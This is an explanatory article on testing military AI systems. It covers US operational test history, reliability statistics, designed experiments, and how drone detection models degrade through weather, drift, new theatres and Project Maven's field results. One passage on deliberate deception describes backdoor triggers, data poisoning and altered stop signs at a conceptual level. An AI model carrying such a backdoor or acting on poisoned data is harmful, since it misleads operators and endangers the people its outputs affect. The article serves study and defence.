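# Testing military AI systems when conditions degrade, and deciding what to test from the mission down

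## Operational testing before AI, and the terms it uses

Armed forces use test and evaluation to find out what a weapon, vehicle or other system can do, and where it fails, before they buy it in quantity. Testers run trials and collect data, and evaluators compare the results with what the system should have done. The process is decades older than AI, but armed forces now also apply it to AI-enabled systems. An AI-enabled system is a complete system, including its sensors, software, operators and procedures, in which an AI model performs at least one function. One example is a surveillance drone with an AI model that marks vehicles in the camera images.

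A drone of this kind may find nearly every vehicle on a test range in summer, then miss many of them over snow, through a scratched lens, or when an opponent covers its trucks with netting. This is operational degradation, the loss of one or more of a system's qualities outside the conditions in which its developers built and tested it. Testers first developed methods for finding such losses in hardware, and the fullest public record of those methods comes from the United States.

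### Terms

Several everyday words have narrower meanings in testing.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled system | A complete system, with its sensors, software, operators and procedures, in which an AI model does at least one function | A drone, its camera and its crew, with a model that marks vehicles in the images |
| Quality attribute | A measurable property of a system beyond its basic function, such as security or response time | The mark appears within two seconds of a vehicle entering the picture |
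| Robustness | How far performance holds up when inputs or conditions change | The drone finds 92 per cent of vehicles in clear air and 88 per cent in haze |
| Reliability | The probability that a system does its task without failure for a stated time or number of uses under stated conditions | A four-hour summer patrol has a 90 per cent chance of ending without a fault that stops the mission |
| Resilience | The ability to resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a disturbance so that the mission can go on | Jamming cuts off satellite navigation, and the drone steers by landmarks and finishes its patrol |
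| Operating envelope | The stated set of conditions in which a system should work and for which there is test evidence | Daylight, below 3,000 metres, no falling snow |
| Risk | The chance of a failure, taken together with the harm it would do | The model misses a missile launcher in haze, and a convoy drives into range |
| Mitigation | A change in design, procedure, training or permitted use that makes a failure less likely or less harmful | A second sensor must confirm that a road is empty before a convoy uses it |

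Reliability and robustness are easy to confuse. The US Army Developmental Test Command's *Test Operations Procedure (TOP) 1-1-030 RAM-D and ILS Analysis* (2008), a manual for analysts of equipment trials, ties reliability to a specified interval and stated conditions. A drone that completes 98 of 100 patrols in a dry summer is therefore reliable in those conditions. Its robustness depends on how well it maintains that completion rate in worse weather, such as in November.

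### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still working on a system. It shows whether the system meets its specification and where it fails. In operational testing, typical users operate the system in realistic conditions to show whether it can do its mission. In a developmental test of the drone, engineers might measure how small an object the camera can resolve from 3,000 metres. In an operational test, an ordinary crew would fly it at night against soldiers trying to hide their trucks, and the testers would record whether the commander received a warning in time.

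The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of testing in the US Department of the Air Force, describes the traditional test sequence for aircraft. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing. If it fails there, it returns to developmental testing, where testers recheck it against its specification and contract. It goes to operational units only after passing both kinds of test.

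In the United States, the main decision that depends on operational testing is whether to begin full-rate production. Manufacturers first build a limited number of systems, a stage called low-rate initial production. The National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998) explains that, by law, a major programme may not go beyond that stage until its initial operational testing is complete. A senior official must then report whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. "Effective" refers to how well representative users accomplish the mission with the system, in the environment and against the threats that planners expect. "Suitable" refers to whether a force can keep the system in satisfactory use, which includes its reliability, maintenance, safety and transport. Many officials have come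 to see operational testing as a final examination that a system passes or fails, although they can also postpone the decision and order more development and testing.

Different people run developmental and operational tests. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) set out their roles in *Test and Evaluation* (2020). Contractors and government engineers carry out developmental testing within a programme, under a programme manager and a chief developmental tester. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering makes policy for it. Operational test agencies in the military services carry out operational testing. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (whose office is abbreviated DOT&E) approves their plans for major programmes and reports on the results. A separate instruction, *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), has since replaced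 the rules on operational testing.

The two kinds of testing are less separate than they were. The 2020 instruction directed programmes to plan the tests together and share the data wherever they could, because faults cost less to fix before the design is final. But shared testing does not replace the initial operational test that the law requires before full-rate production.

### Why Congress created an independent test office

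Before the 1970s, each American service planned, ran and judged its own operational tests with little supervision. According to the National Research Council, test agencies often answered to the organisations developing the weapons, lost staff quickly, and rarely reported results directly to decision-makers. A presidential commission, the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, reported on the Pentagon in July 1970. According to the department's acquisition magazine, Defense AT&L (2014), Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard then created the post of director for test and evaluation, the Pentagon's first. In 1971 Congress began to require reports on operational test results, and the services were ordered to give operational testing to commands independent of the developers.

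Congress went further in 1983 and created DOT&E. GAO's *Impact of DOD's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (1997), a review by the audit office of Congress, attributes the decision to reports of conflicts of interest in the oversight of testing, which had led to inadequate tests and to new systems that performed poorly in the field. Pentagon leaders objected vehemently, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, a commentary from a Washington research institute. Congress protected the new office with rules on how its director is appointed, reports and is removed. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director's reports go straight to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, as DOT&E's *Background* notes. Under the statute, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, a president who removes the director must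 give both houses of Congress the reasons.

The National Research Council traced the conflict of interest to career incentives. Programme managers earn promotion when their programme reaches its next milestone, so they have a strong incentive to keep to the schedule and leave deficiencies to be fixed later. They also have an incentive to withhold bad news that could delay or end the programme. Even an honest manager may hold back news of a fault he knows is easy to correct, because legislators cannot verify his assurance that it is. The same pressures affect test data through the scoring conference, a meeting of six to eight people that includes representatives of the programme manager. The group decides whether each apparent failure in a test counts as one, so published reliability figures depend on its judgement as well as on the trials.

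GAO examined what DOT&E had changed in 13 weapon programmes, and many of the changes made the tests more realistic. For the Javelin anti-tank missile, DOT&E required soldiers to carry the missiles a representative distance before firing them. Some of the missiles then failed to leave the launch tube, and the Army traced the fault to a badly designed wiring harness, which it redesigned. For the C-17 transport aircraft, DOT&E insisted on a mass parachute drop before the production decision, although the Air Force thought it unnecessary. The tests showed that turbulence behind aircraft in close formation could make parachutes swing, partly deflate or collapse.

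The sensor fuzed weapon, an air-dropped anti-armour munition, shows how testing establishes an operating envelope. After a first round of trials that ended in 1992, the Air Force judged the weapon suitable and effective for combat. DOT&E judged it only potentially suitable and effective from the same trials, and required a second round with countermeasures, realistic targets, and all-weather and all-altitude testing at many sites. In 1996, DOT&E found the weapon effective and suitable when aircraft released it at low altitude, in level flight or a shallow dive. Effectiveness fell as altitude, dive angle and time of flight increased.

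Congress gave the director of DOT&E a say in the production decision but left the decision to others, so production could go ahead despite a bad report. DOT&E found the M1A2 tank unsuitable because, among other faults, its turret moved without a command and its machine gun could fire by accident. The Pentagon still approved full-rate production, and the Army needed two rounds of follow-on testing to show that it had fixed the safety problems. Joint STARS, a surveillance aircraft with a ground-scanning radar, went into full-rate production after demonstrating 18 of 71 performance criteria. Foelber and Hamm had argued in *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, a Heritage Foundation paper from the campaign for testing reform, that reform would also require a willingness to cancel weapons that fail.

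The value of the extra tests was also in dispute. A Pentagon advisory panel concluded in 1993 that DOT&E promoted unnecessary oversight and demanded too much detail, and service testers told GAO that many of the additional trials were needless or beyond their resources. GAO sided with DOT&E. It had also testified in 1994 against a proposal to cut the office's authority, though in 1987 it had found that DOT&E had copied passages of the services' own reports word for word. GAO's 13 cases are good evidence that realistic trials find faults that technical tests miss, but weaker evidence of how often they do, since some added trials found nothing wrong. One Javelin test, for instance, confirmed that more than 50 design changes had done no harm.

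### How a detection model learns, and how testers score it

Every one of these disputes concerned what counts as a success. For an AI model the answer starts with how developers make it.

In ordinary software a programmer writes the decision rules, whereas a machine-learning model's rules come from data. As *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) describes, a developer gives a learning algorithm a training dataset and some settings, and the algorithm works through the data repeatedly until it arrives at a decision rule. For the drone, the data might be thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around every vehicle. The algorithm compares the model's output with those boxes and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the difference. Developers then test the model on labelled images kept out of training.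 A vehicle that the model fails to mark is a missed detection, and a mark where there is no vehicle is a false alarm. The model scores each possible detection and marks those that score above a threshold chosen by the developers. A lower threshold means fewer missed detections and more false alarms.

The mix of test images affects the result as much as the threshold does. Suppose each image holds one vehicle or none, and a model misses 10 per cent of the vehicles and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the empty images. In a test set of 1,000 images, half with a vehicle, it produces 450 correct marks and 10 false ones, so 98 per cent of its marks are right. On a patrol where only one image in 100 holds a vehicle, the same model with the same error rates produces 90 correct marks and 198 false ones in 10,000 images. Only 31 per cent of its marks are then right, and the crew will soon stop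 looking at them.

### How many successes are enough

Even with an agreed definition of success, testers can run only a limited number of trials. Equipment testers often ask how many successes in a row they need to demonstrate a required reliability.

Let R be the probability that the system succeeds in a single trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of two successes in a row is R × R, and the probability of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. An unreliable system is unlikely to produce a long unbroken run. Testers therefore choose n so that a system whose reliability is only just R would have no more than a small chance, 1 − C, of coming through without a failure. C is the confidence level. At the boundary,

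Rⁿ = 1 − C.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(R) = ln(1 − C), and so

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

which testers round up to the next whole number.

To show 90 per cent reliability with 80 per cent confidence, n = ln(0.20) / ln(0.90) = 15.3, so the system must succeed in 16 out of 16 trials. To show 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, so it must succeed in 299 out of 299. The Army's manual gives an intermediate example, in which 95 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence requires 45 out of 45. The number of trials quickly becomes impractical as the required reliability rises. Benedict (1968), in *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items*, calculated that showing 99.9 per cent reliability would take about 1,200 firings even at 70 per cent confidence, and each firing destroys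 the item.

A confidence level of 80 per cent means that a system below the required reliability would pass the test no more than one time in five, which is not the same as an 80 per cent chance that the system meets the requirement. Benedict, an engineer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, asked how much the distinction matters. The equation went back to telephone engineers of the 1920s, who knew from earlier shipments of parts what quality to expect, but rocket parts often had no such history. He showed that if every failure rate is equally likely before the test, the probability that the reliability is at least R is 1 − Rⁿ⁺¹, as though the item had passed one more trial. For 16 successes and a reliability of 90 per cent, that is 83 per cent instead of 81. The answer depends on the starting assumption, but the simple formula is a fair approximation for a buyer with no history to go on.

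A reliability figure is almost meaningless without its confidence level because, as Benedict also pointed out, a single result supports many different claims. Five successes in five trials show 90 per cent reliability with 41 per cent confidence, or 50 per cent reliability with 97 per cent confidence.

Good systems can also fail this kind of test. A system with a true reliability of 95 per cent has only a 44 per cent chance of completing 16 trials without a failure, so it will probably fail a test meant to show 90 per cent reliability. If testers plan to allow one failure, they need 29 trials instead of 16. The Army's manual gives a similar rule for equipment that runs continuously. To show a required average time between failures with 90 per cent confidence, the item must run for 2.3 times that average without a failure, or 4.0 times with one.

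Real tests often fall short of such numbers. According to the manual, Army durability tests generally use fewer than ten samples, and even ten successes out of ten show only 79 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence. The manual tells analysts to state in the test plan that a test of this size cannot demonstrate the requirement. Small samples are one of several difficulties. Case studies by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) also trace poor reliability in military systems to unrealistic requirements, too little developmental test time, disputes over scoring, and failure to correct problems found in early tests.

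The formula holds only under four assumptions. First, the trials must be independent. For example, 299 images from one flight over one village amount to far fewer than 299 independent trials, because they share the same light, camera and terrain. Second, testers must fix the number of trials beforehand and not stop when the results look good. Third, the probability of success must be the same in every trial, so nobody can alter the system during the test. Fourth, the test conditions must be like those of use. The Army describes those conditions in a mission profile, which states how and where soldiers will use the equipment. If the profile gives the percentage of use in each environment, the test must follow the same percentages.

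### Choosing the conditions

A single success rate doesn't show the conditions in which the failures occurred. In a designed experiment, testers vary the conditions according to a plan so they can tell which ones matter. A factor is a condition they vary, such as altitude, and a level is one of its settings, such as low, medium or high. In an early example from GAO's cases, DOT&E had the Air Force try a radar improvement for the AWACS early-warning aircraft over eight combinations of terrain in the United States and Europe.

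For the drone, testers might pick six factors: altitude, time of day, weather, terrain, type of vehicle and camouflage. With three levels each, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations. A test plan that includes all of them is called a full factorial design. It reveals interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, fog might prevent a few detections at low altitude and nearly all of them at high altitude. But at 16 flights per combination, enough to show 90 per cent reliability with 80 per cent confidence in each one, the drone would have to fly 11,664 times.

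A fractional factorial design keeps a balanced part of the full set. For six factors at three levels, the usual sizes are 243, 81 or 27 combinations. What the testers give up is the ability to tell some effects apart, and a smaller case makes this easy to see. Take three factors with two levels each: altitude (low or high), time (day or night) and weather (clear or fog). The full design has eight combinations, and a half fraction keeps four of them:

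- low, day, fog
- low, night, clear
- high, day, clear
- high, night, fog

Each level appears twice, so the testers can compare fog with clear air. If detections drop in the two runs with fog, the cause may be the fog or an interaction between altitude and light, because those are also the only runs that pair low altitude with day and high altitude with night. No analysis of these four runs can separate the two explanations, so testers have to assume that the interaction is small or fly more runs. The 27-run design for six factors has the same weakness, since it mixes the effect of each single factor with interactions between others. A well-chosen 81-run design avoids this, although some interactions remain mixed with each other.

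Pairwise designs come from software testing and cut the number much further. They guarantee only that, for any two factors, every pairing of their levels appears in at least one test, such as fog with high altitude or night with netting. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, making 135 pairings. Each test covers 15 of them, and 12 well-chosen tests are enough to cover all 135.

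Cutting the number of tests from 729 to 12 means that some failures requiring three conditions at once can be missed. There are 540 possible three-way combinations, and 12 tests can contain at most 240 of them, so a failure that occurs only in fog, at high altitude, against a netted truck may go undetected. Most pairings also appear just once or twice, which may be enough to find a fault but not to measure how often it occurs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite empirical studies in which interactions among six or fewer inputs accounted for most failures in software. That is a good reason to test programs with dozens of inputs using combinatorial testing, the wider family of methods that cover every combination of two, three or more inputs. The finding is less useful for a drone test with six factors, where covering all six-way interactions means flying all 729 combinations. The results also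 depend on the testers having listed the right factors, since a test design will not include a scratched lens, for example, if nobody thought of it.

### The assumption behind these methods

Operational trials, the zero-failure formula and designed experiments all assume that troops will use the same system that was tested, and that the test conditions represent those of use. With hardware, people could usually see when this assumption no longer held. The Javelin's design changes, for example, were made one at a time and recorded, so DOT&E could point to them and demand a new test.

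The National Academies concluded in 2023 that the division between developmental and operational testing was not designed for AI and fails when applied to it, although it had worked well for most Air Force weapons for about 70 years. Deployed models will meet conditions that their training data did not include, and developers respond by retraining them. Each retraining produces a new version, so strictly speaking, the count of successes restarts at zero.

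## How deployed AI models lose robustness and reliability

Some of the first AI models that American troops used on operations came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in April 2017. The models were meant to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video, because there was far too much for people to watch. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a team of analysts working around the clock could analyse only a fraction of the data from one drone's sensors. In an early demonstration, a start-up's model put a white dot on the screen whenever a chosen object appeared. The demonstration impressed the deputy secretary of defense, who later approved the project.

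The models were deployed in Somalia before the end of the year and performed badly. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the programme, described the problems to Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). The software examined each video frame separately, so its marks on objects flickered. For example, if a model detects a parked truck in 90 per cent of the frames in a 30-frame-per-second video, the mark is missing from three frames every second. The software also marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using it. A project member then worked beside them to adjust it, and in one live operation a model detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Even so, more than half of the detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book by Kraus (2026).

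### Why conditions matter so much

A vehicle detection model relies on whatever features distinguished vehicles from their surroundings in its training images. Some of these features, such as wheels and straight edges, are part of the vehicle, while others depend on the location. If all the training images show dark trucks on pale dust, the model can score well by finding dark patches on a pale background. It will then miss trucks on dark soil, and testing it on more images of trucks on pale dust won't reveal the weakness.

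A simple average shows how this affects the overall figures. Let w be the share of images taken in a given condition and a the detection rate in that condition. The overall detection rate is the sum of w × a over all conditions. Suppose a model finds 95 per cent of vehicles in clear air, 70 per cent in haze and 40 per cent in snow. If the test images are 90 per cent clear, 8 per cent hazy and 2 per cent snowy, the overall rate is

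0.90 × 95 + 0.08 × 70 + 0.02 × 40 = 91.9 per cent.

In a winter month when 40 per cent of images are clear, 30 per cent hazy and 30 per cent snowy, the same model finds 71 per cent. Testers can predict this drop if they know the rate for each condition, but they have no rate to use for a condition missing from the test images.

The National Academies' study of Air Force testing, which found the old test sequence unsuited to AI, also has a chapter on these failures. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) defines "AI corruption" as deliberate or unintentional manipulation of a system's data, hardware or software that makes its results missing, inaccurate or misleading, denies or degrades its use, or exposes hidden training information. By this definition, fog on a sensor and an enemy break-in can both cause AI corruption. Grouping them makes sense from the operator's side,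 because a missed launcher looks the same on the screen whatever the cause, but the remedies are very different.

### Degraded inputs

The simplest failures occur when the scene is familiar but the image is poor. Haze lowers the contrast between a vehicle and the ground. Motion blur smears edges across neighbouring pixels, so a small vehicle can merge with the road. Snow covers the roofs, tracks and shadows that a model may depend on. A scratch or dirt on the lens puts the same flaw in the same part of every frame. Even a better replacement sensor may cause trouble, because its colours, resolution and noise differ from those in the training images.

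When a model becomes less robust, the operator usually sees fewer marks, or marks that come and go. Manson told Hendrix that spray on the lens of a drone boat could interrupt a model's tracking of a ship. The National Academies warn that a model trained without data from below-freezing weather will be inaccurate in it. They also say that even updating a sensor's software can shift the data, and that noise invisible to the human eye can change a model's answer.

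Researchers have measured these losses in a standard way since 2019, when Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used software to damage the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in 15 ways, including motion blur, snow, frost, fog, low contrast and several kinds of noise. Each kind of damage came in five strengths, making 75 damaged versions of the set. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked others not to train models on these kinds of damage, because they wanted to test models on conditions they had not met in training.

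To compare models, they added up a model's error rates at the five strengths and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ for the model) / (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ for AlexNet).

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 kinds of damage, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a much stronger classifier from 2015, scored about 77, mainly because it was more accurate on clean images, not because it was more robust. AlexNet's accuracy fell from about 57 per cent on clean images to 21 per cent on damaged ones, and ResNet-50's fell from about 76 to 39, so both lost more than 35 percentage points.

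Detectors, which must locate objects as well as name them, also performed worse on damaged images. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Claudio Michaelis and colleagues applied the same 15 kinds of damage to three detection datasets. Standard detectors fell to between 30 and 60 per cent of their original performance. Adding artificially restyled images to the training data recovered a substantial part of the loss.

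Models have improved a great deal since then. DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained on far more images and released in 2023, had a mean corruption error of about 28. The 2019 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a current model loses in fog. They also come from ordinary photographs degraded by computer, most of them showing one large object, whereas a truck seen from 3,000 metres may cover only a few dozen pixels.

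Newer models that combine images with text can fail in a way that is harder to notice. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), Shaoyuan Xie, Lingdong Kong and colleagues tested 12 of these models on 19,200 driving frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs. They asked the questions with clean images, damaged images and no image. When the image was damaged or missing, the models often still gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or the wording of the question. A steady score on damaged images may therefore show only that a model made little use of the images. Testers can check for this by removing the images and seeing whether the score falls.

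### Drift

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in the relation between those inputs and the right answer. Statisticians write the first as a change in P(x), how often each kind of input x occurs, and the second as a change in P(y | x), the probability of each answer y for a given input. For the surveillance drone, the inputs drift as leaves fall and dust builds up on the lens. The relation changes if an opponent starts moving missiles in ordinary farm trucks, because the images still look the same but "civilian vehicle" is now sometimes the wrong answer. Engineers can look for the first kind of drift by comparing new images with old ones, but to find the second, they also need to know what the trucks were carrying.

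Drift reduces reliability, sometimes so slowly that the operator sees nothing unusual on any single day. Suppose a drone passes 45 trials out of 45. This shows 95 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence, assuming a constant probability of success. But if the drone's true success rate is 98 per cent on the day of the test and falls by one percentage point a month, it will be below 95 per cent after four months.

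The National Academies list changing landscapes in satellite images and dirty sensors as causes of gradual loss of reliability, and call detecting such shifts a major challenge. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and its partners, adds failing actuators and material fatigue. A worn camera mount, for example, can change the angle of every picture. The paper also notes that a model that keeps learning after delivery changes even if its surroundings stay the same.

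The best-known experiment on ageing in AI models is *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models*, by Daniel Vela and colleagues (2022). It tested four standard kinds of model, from a simple linear one to a neural network, on 32 datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. The researchers trained models on past data, left them unchanged, and compared their prediction error over time with their error just after training. They reported degradation in 91 per cent of cases.

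The 91 per cent figure is the share of model and dataset combinations in which quality declined over time. People often repeat it as the broader claim that 91 per cent of AI models degrade. It does not show how large the decline was or whether it would have mattered to a user. The models also predicted numbers from tables of records rather than detecting objects in images.

The patterns of ageing are more useful to a military tester than the percentage. Some models got worse gradually. Others held steady for a long time and then failed abruptly, which a yearly check could miss. In some, the average error changed little while the spread of errors widened, so a tester who checked only the average could miss the change. Different models trained on the same data could also age differently, so the age of a dataset alone does not show when a model needs replacing.

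### New places and new targets

The conditions a model faces can also change suddenly when a force moves it to another country. Manson's book *Project Maven* has the clearest published example, repeated in The Economist's review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026). Models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The review does not define success or give the number of images, so the figures are best taken as evidence of a large drop rather than a measurement of its size.

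The same happened in Ukraine in 2022. The models were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks, Manson said in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, an interview for the Carnegie Endowment (Bateman and Manson, 2026). American teams gathered more satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and had companies retrain the models overnight. A single model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to The Economist's review, and the project cut more than 1,500 models down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

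Models struggle with new kinds of targets even in a familiar place, as the Maven models did with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Whether a model should label such a wreck as a tank also depends on the mission, since someone counting losses needs to include it but a gunner looking for a target does not.

When a model loses robustness in this way, the operator may see many wrong marks, few marks, or both. The early models labelled clouds over Somalia as school buses and, the next year, trees in Afghanistan as people. Operators could easily see these errors, but nothing on the screen alerts them when a model misses half the people against a jungle background.

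Pentagon testers knew of the problem by 2022, when Jane Pinelis of the Pentagon's AI office told a workshop about a check on whether a model performs as well in a new environment as it did in bench tests. Asked how her office would handle changes in environment, she said it would train with the data it had, but much of the learning would have to come after fielding, according to the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023). This may be unavoidable in a new theatre of war, but it means that testing continues into the first weeks of use.

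### Deliberate deception and poisoned data

Unlike weather, an opponent can adapt to a model. The simplest methods are netting, smoke, decoys and concealment, which are all older than AI. They reduce robustness, and a crew may see an empty field where vehicles are hidden or mistake a row of decoys for real vehicles. In a well-known experiment, researchers altered the appearance of stop signs so that a classifier took them for speed limit signs, though people could still read them correctly.

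Poisoned data can compromise a model's integrity before it is fielded. Developers often start from public datasets or borrowed software, and an opponent who tampers with either may influence what the model learns. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, so it passes ordinary accuracy tests. The National Academies judge it intractable to test for every possible trigger, so they emphasize protecting the data and monitoring the model in use. Retraining on data from the field gives the opponent another chance to poison the data, by influencing what the sensors record.

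Specialists disagree about how practical the more technical attacks are. The National Academies found that existing research mostly assumes the attacker has unimpeded access to the model, which is unlikely with a protected Air Force system. They concluded that ordinary weaknesses in software and networks may be the larger risk. But the same chapter describes two ways around the protections. An attack developed on an accessible model sometimes works on a different one, and an opponent can change the scene in front of the camera without touching any computer. A drone that looks at enemy vehicles all day is always exposed to this second kind of attack.

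Developers can train a model on examples of attacks, but the National Academies found that ordinary performance often falls as resistance to attack improves, and that defences built for known attacks do not work against novel ones. They also found little understanding of how such attacks affect people and AI working together. Kapusta and colleagues point out that a cybersecurity team may test only familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks only the mechanical parts. Each can then approve its share of the system, though neither has examined what happens when someone manipulates the sensor's input.

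### Failures around the model

A model can also work exactly as it did in the laboratory while the system around it fails. The first Maven models did not fit well with the older military computers in Somalia. Manson told Hendrix that the project later had serious difficulty putting its models onto drones from commercial makers.

| Failure | What changes | Quality that falls | What the operator sees |
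|---|---|---|---|
| A weak or lost data link | Images arrive late, heavily compressed or not at all | Response time and availability | Marks stay on the map after the vehicles have moved |
| Too little computing power | The processor skips frames or runs a smaller model | Response time, then accuracy | Targets that appear briefly go unmarked |
| A changed component upstream | New camera software, for example, resizes or recolours images before the model receives them | Compatibility, then accuracy | Detections drop after an update, with no fault message |
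| Retraining that breaks an old ability | The model's internal numbers | Reliability in the older conditions | The new version is better in snow and worse in summer |

Limited computing power can make a drone miss more objects because it processes fewer frames per second. Suppose a truck crosses a gap between two buildings in a fifth of a second, and the model has a 50 per cent chance of detecting it in any one frame. At 30 frames a second, the truck appears in six frames, and the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98 per cent. If the drone's processor can handle only 10 frames a second, the truck appears in two frames, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.5², or 75 per cent. The real figures would be closer together, because neighbouring frames look alike and the model tends to miss the truck in all of them or in none. A test on a fast computer at headquarters would not measure this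 loss.

Retraining a model for new conditions can make it worse in old ones, because it stores all its abilities in the same set of internal numbers. When developers train it further on snowy images, the algorithm changes those numbers to reduce errors in snow. Unless the training data also includes summer images, this process does nothing to preserve the model's performance in summer. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting. For example, retraining might raise the detection rate in snow from 40 to 80 per cent but lower it in summer from 95 to 85 per cent. A test using only the new winter images would not reveal the summer decline.

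An update to a model can break something that had worked, which engineers call a regression. Kapusta and colleagues recommend periodic retesting and careful version control to catch regressions. Both take time, and the teams supporting Ukraine in 2022 were replacing models overnight. The Pentagon has not published accuracy figures for successive Maven versions, so outsiders cannot tell how often updates caused regressions.

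### Why the failure is often silent

A drone's crew notices an engine failure at once, but a detection model that has stopped being useful is harder to spot because it usually keeps producing output at the normal speed and in the normal format. If the model misses a vehicle, the screen shows an unmarked road, just as it would if the road were empty.

Crews might expect the model's confidence score to warn them. To see why it often doesn't, consider how a typical classifier calculates it. The model first gives each possible answer a raw score, z. It then converts the scores into numbers that add up to one, with a formula called softmax:

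confidence in answer i = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(z) over all the answers).

Suppose the possible answers are truck, car and rock, and their raw scores are 4, 1.5 and 0.5. The formula gives "truck" a confidence of 90 per cent. Then suppose the camera is pointing at a kind of object that was not in the model's training images, and the raw scores are −6, −8.5 and −9.5. The scores are much lower, but the gaps between them are the same, so "truck" gets the same 90 per cent. The formula only compares the listed answers with each other, so it can't show that none of them fits unless the designers add a way to do so. Many detectors score each class separately, which avoids this particular problem, but their scores still depend on patterns from the training images.

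A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right. Engineers can adjust a model to calibrate it, but only for images like those they used to adjust it. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues (2019), compared several methods of estimating uncertainty, partly on Hendrycks and Dietterich's damaged images. Calibration got worse as the damage increased, and good calibration on clean images did not guarantee it on damaged ones. Combining several separately trained models worked best on the damaged images.

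Models that answer in words have the same weakness. In *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), Mirko Borszukovszki and colleagues asked three models that handle both images and text to state their confidence in answers about damaged pictures. The models estimated their own uncertainty less well as the damage worsened, and they were overconfident in most experiments.

The best-known military example is an Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, disclosed in 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his account, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) listed the article that December. The program had done well with data from one sensor, which viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. When testers gave it data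 from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent in the headline was the program's confidence in its own answers, not its measured success rate. Simpson found the overconfidence more worrying than the errors. A commander who trusted that confidence figure would expect about 10 of every 100 answers to be wrong, when the actual number would be about 75.

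Simpson blamed the training data. Defense One's report does not name the program, say how many images the testers used, or explain how they counted a correct answer. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the result can't show which of them lowered accuracy. A designed experiment would have varied them separately. The program was experimental, and no unit had fielded it. The case shows that a military model can be badly wrong with high confidence, but the 25 per cent figure is not an estimate for other systems.

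Engineers can add a separate check, like the one Pinelis described at the 2022 workshop, that measures how far a new image is from the training data. Such checks help with obviously strange images, but the National Academies concluded in 2023 that models cannot robustly detect unfamiliar data.

Two things outside the model also help hide failures. First, testers have labels for their images, while a crew on patrol rarely learns what was really in each picture. When the Maven team wanted to build a model for finding submarines, it discovered that P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission. Without stored data, nobody can go back and count what a model missed. Second, operators may stop checking the model's output. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A person working at that pace will probably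 catch a cloud labelled as a bus but could easily approve a civilian truck labelled as a military one.

### The published figures for Project Maven

The most widely quoted accuracy figures for a fielded military model come from Manson's February 2024 Bloomberg report on Maven. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the system heavily, correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. On a snowy day, Maven's accuracy could drop to around 30 per cent.

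These numbers fit the pattern of the experiments and come from a reporter with unusual access to the programme. But they are press figures, and the test behind them is not public, so it is unclear how many images it used, from which sensors and distances, how long the soldiers had to look, or whether they saw the same images as the software. Soldiers also find white landscapes difficult, and there is no published human figure for snow, so the drop to 30 per cent does not show how much worse than a person Maven was in those conditions.

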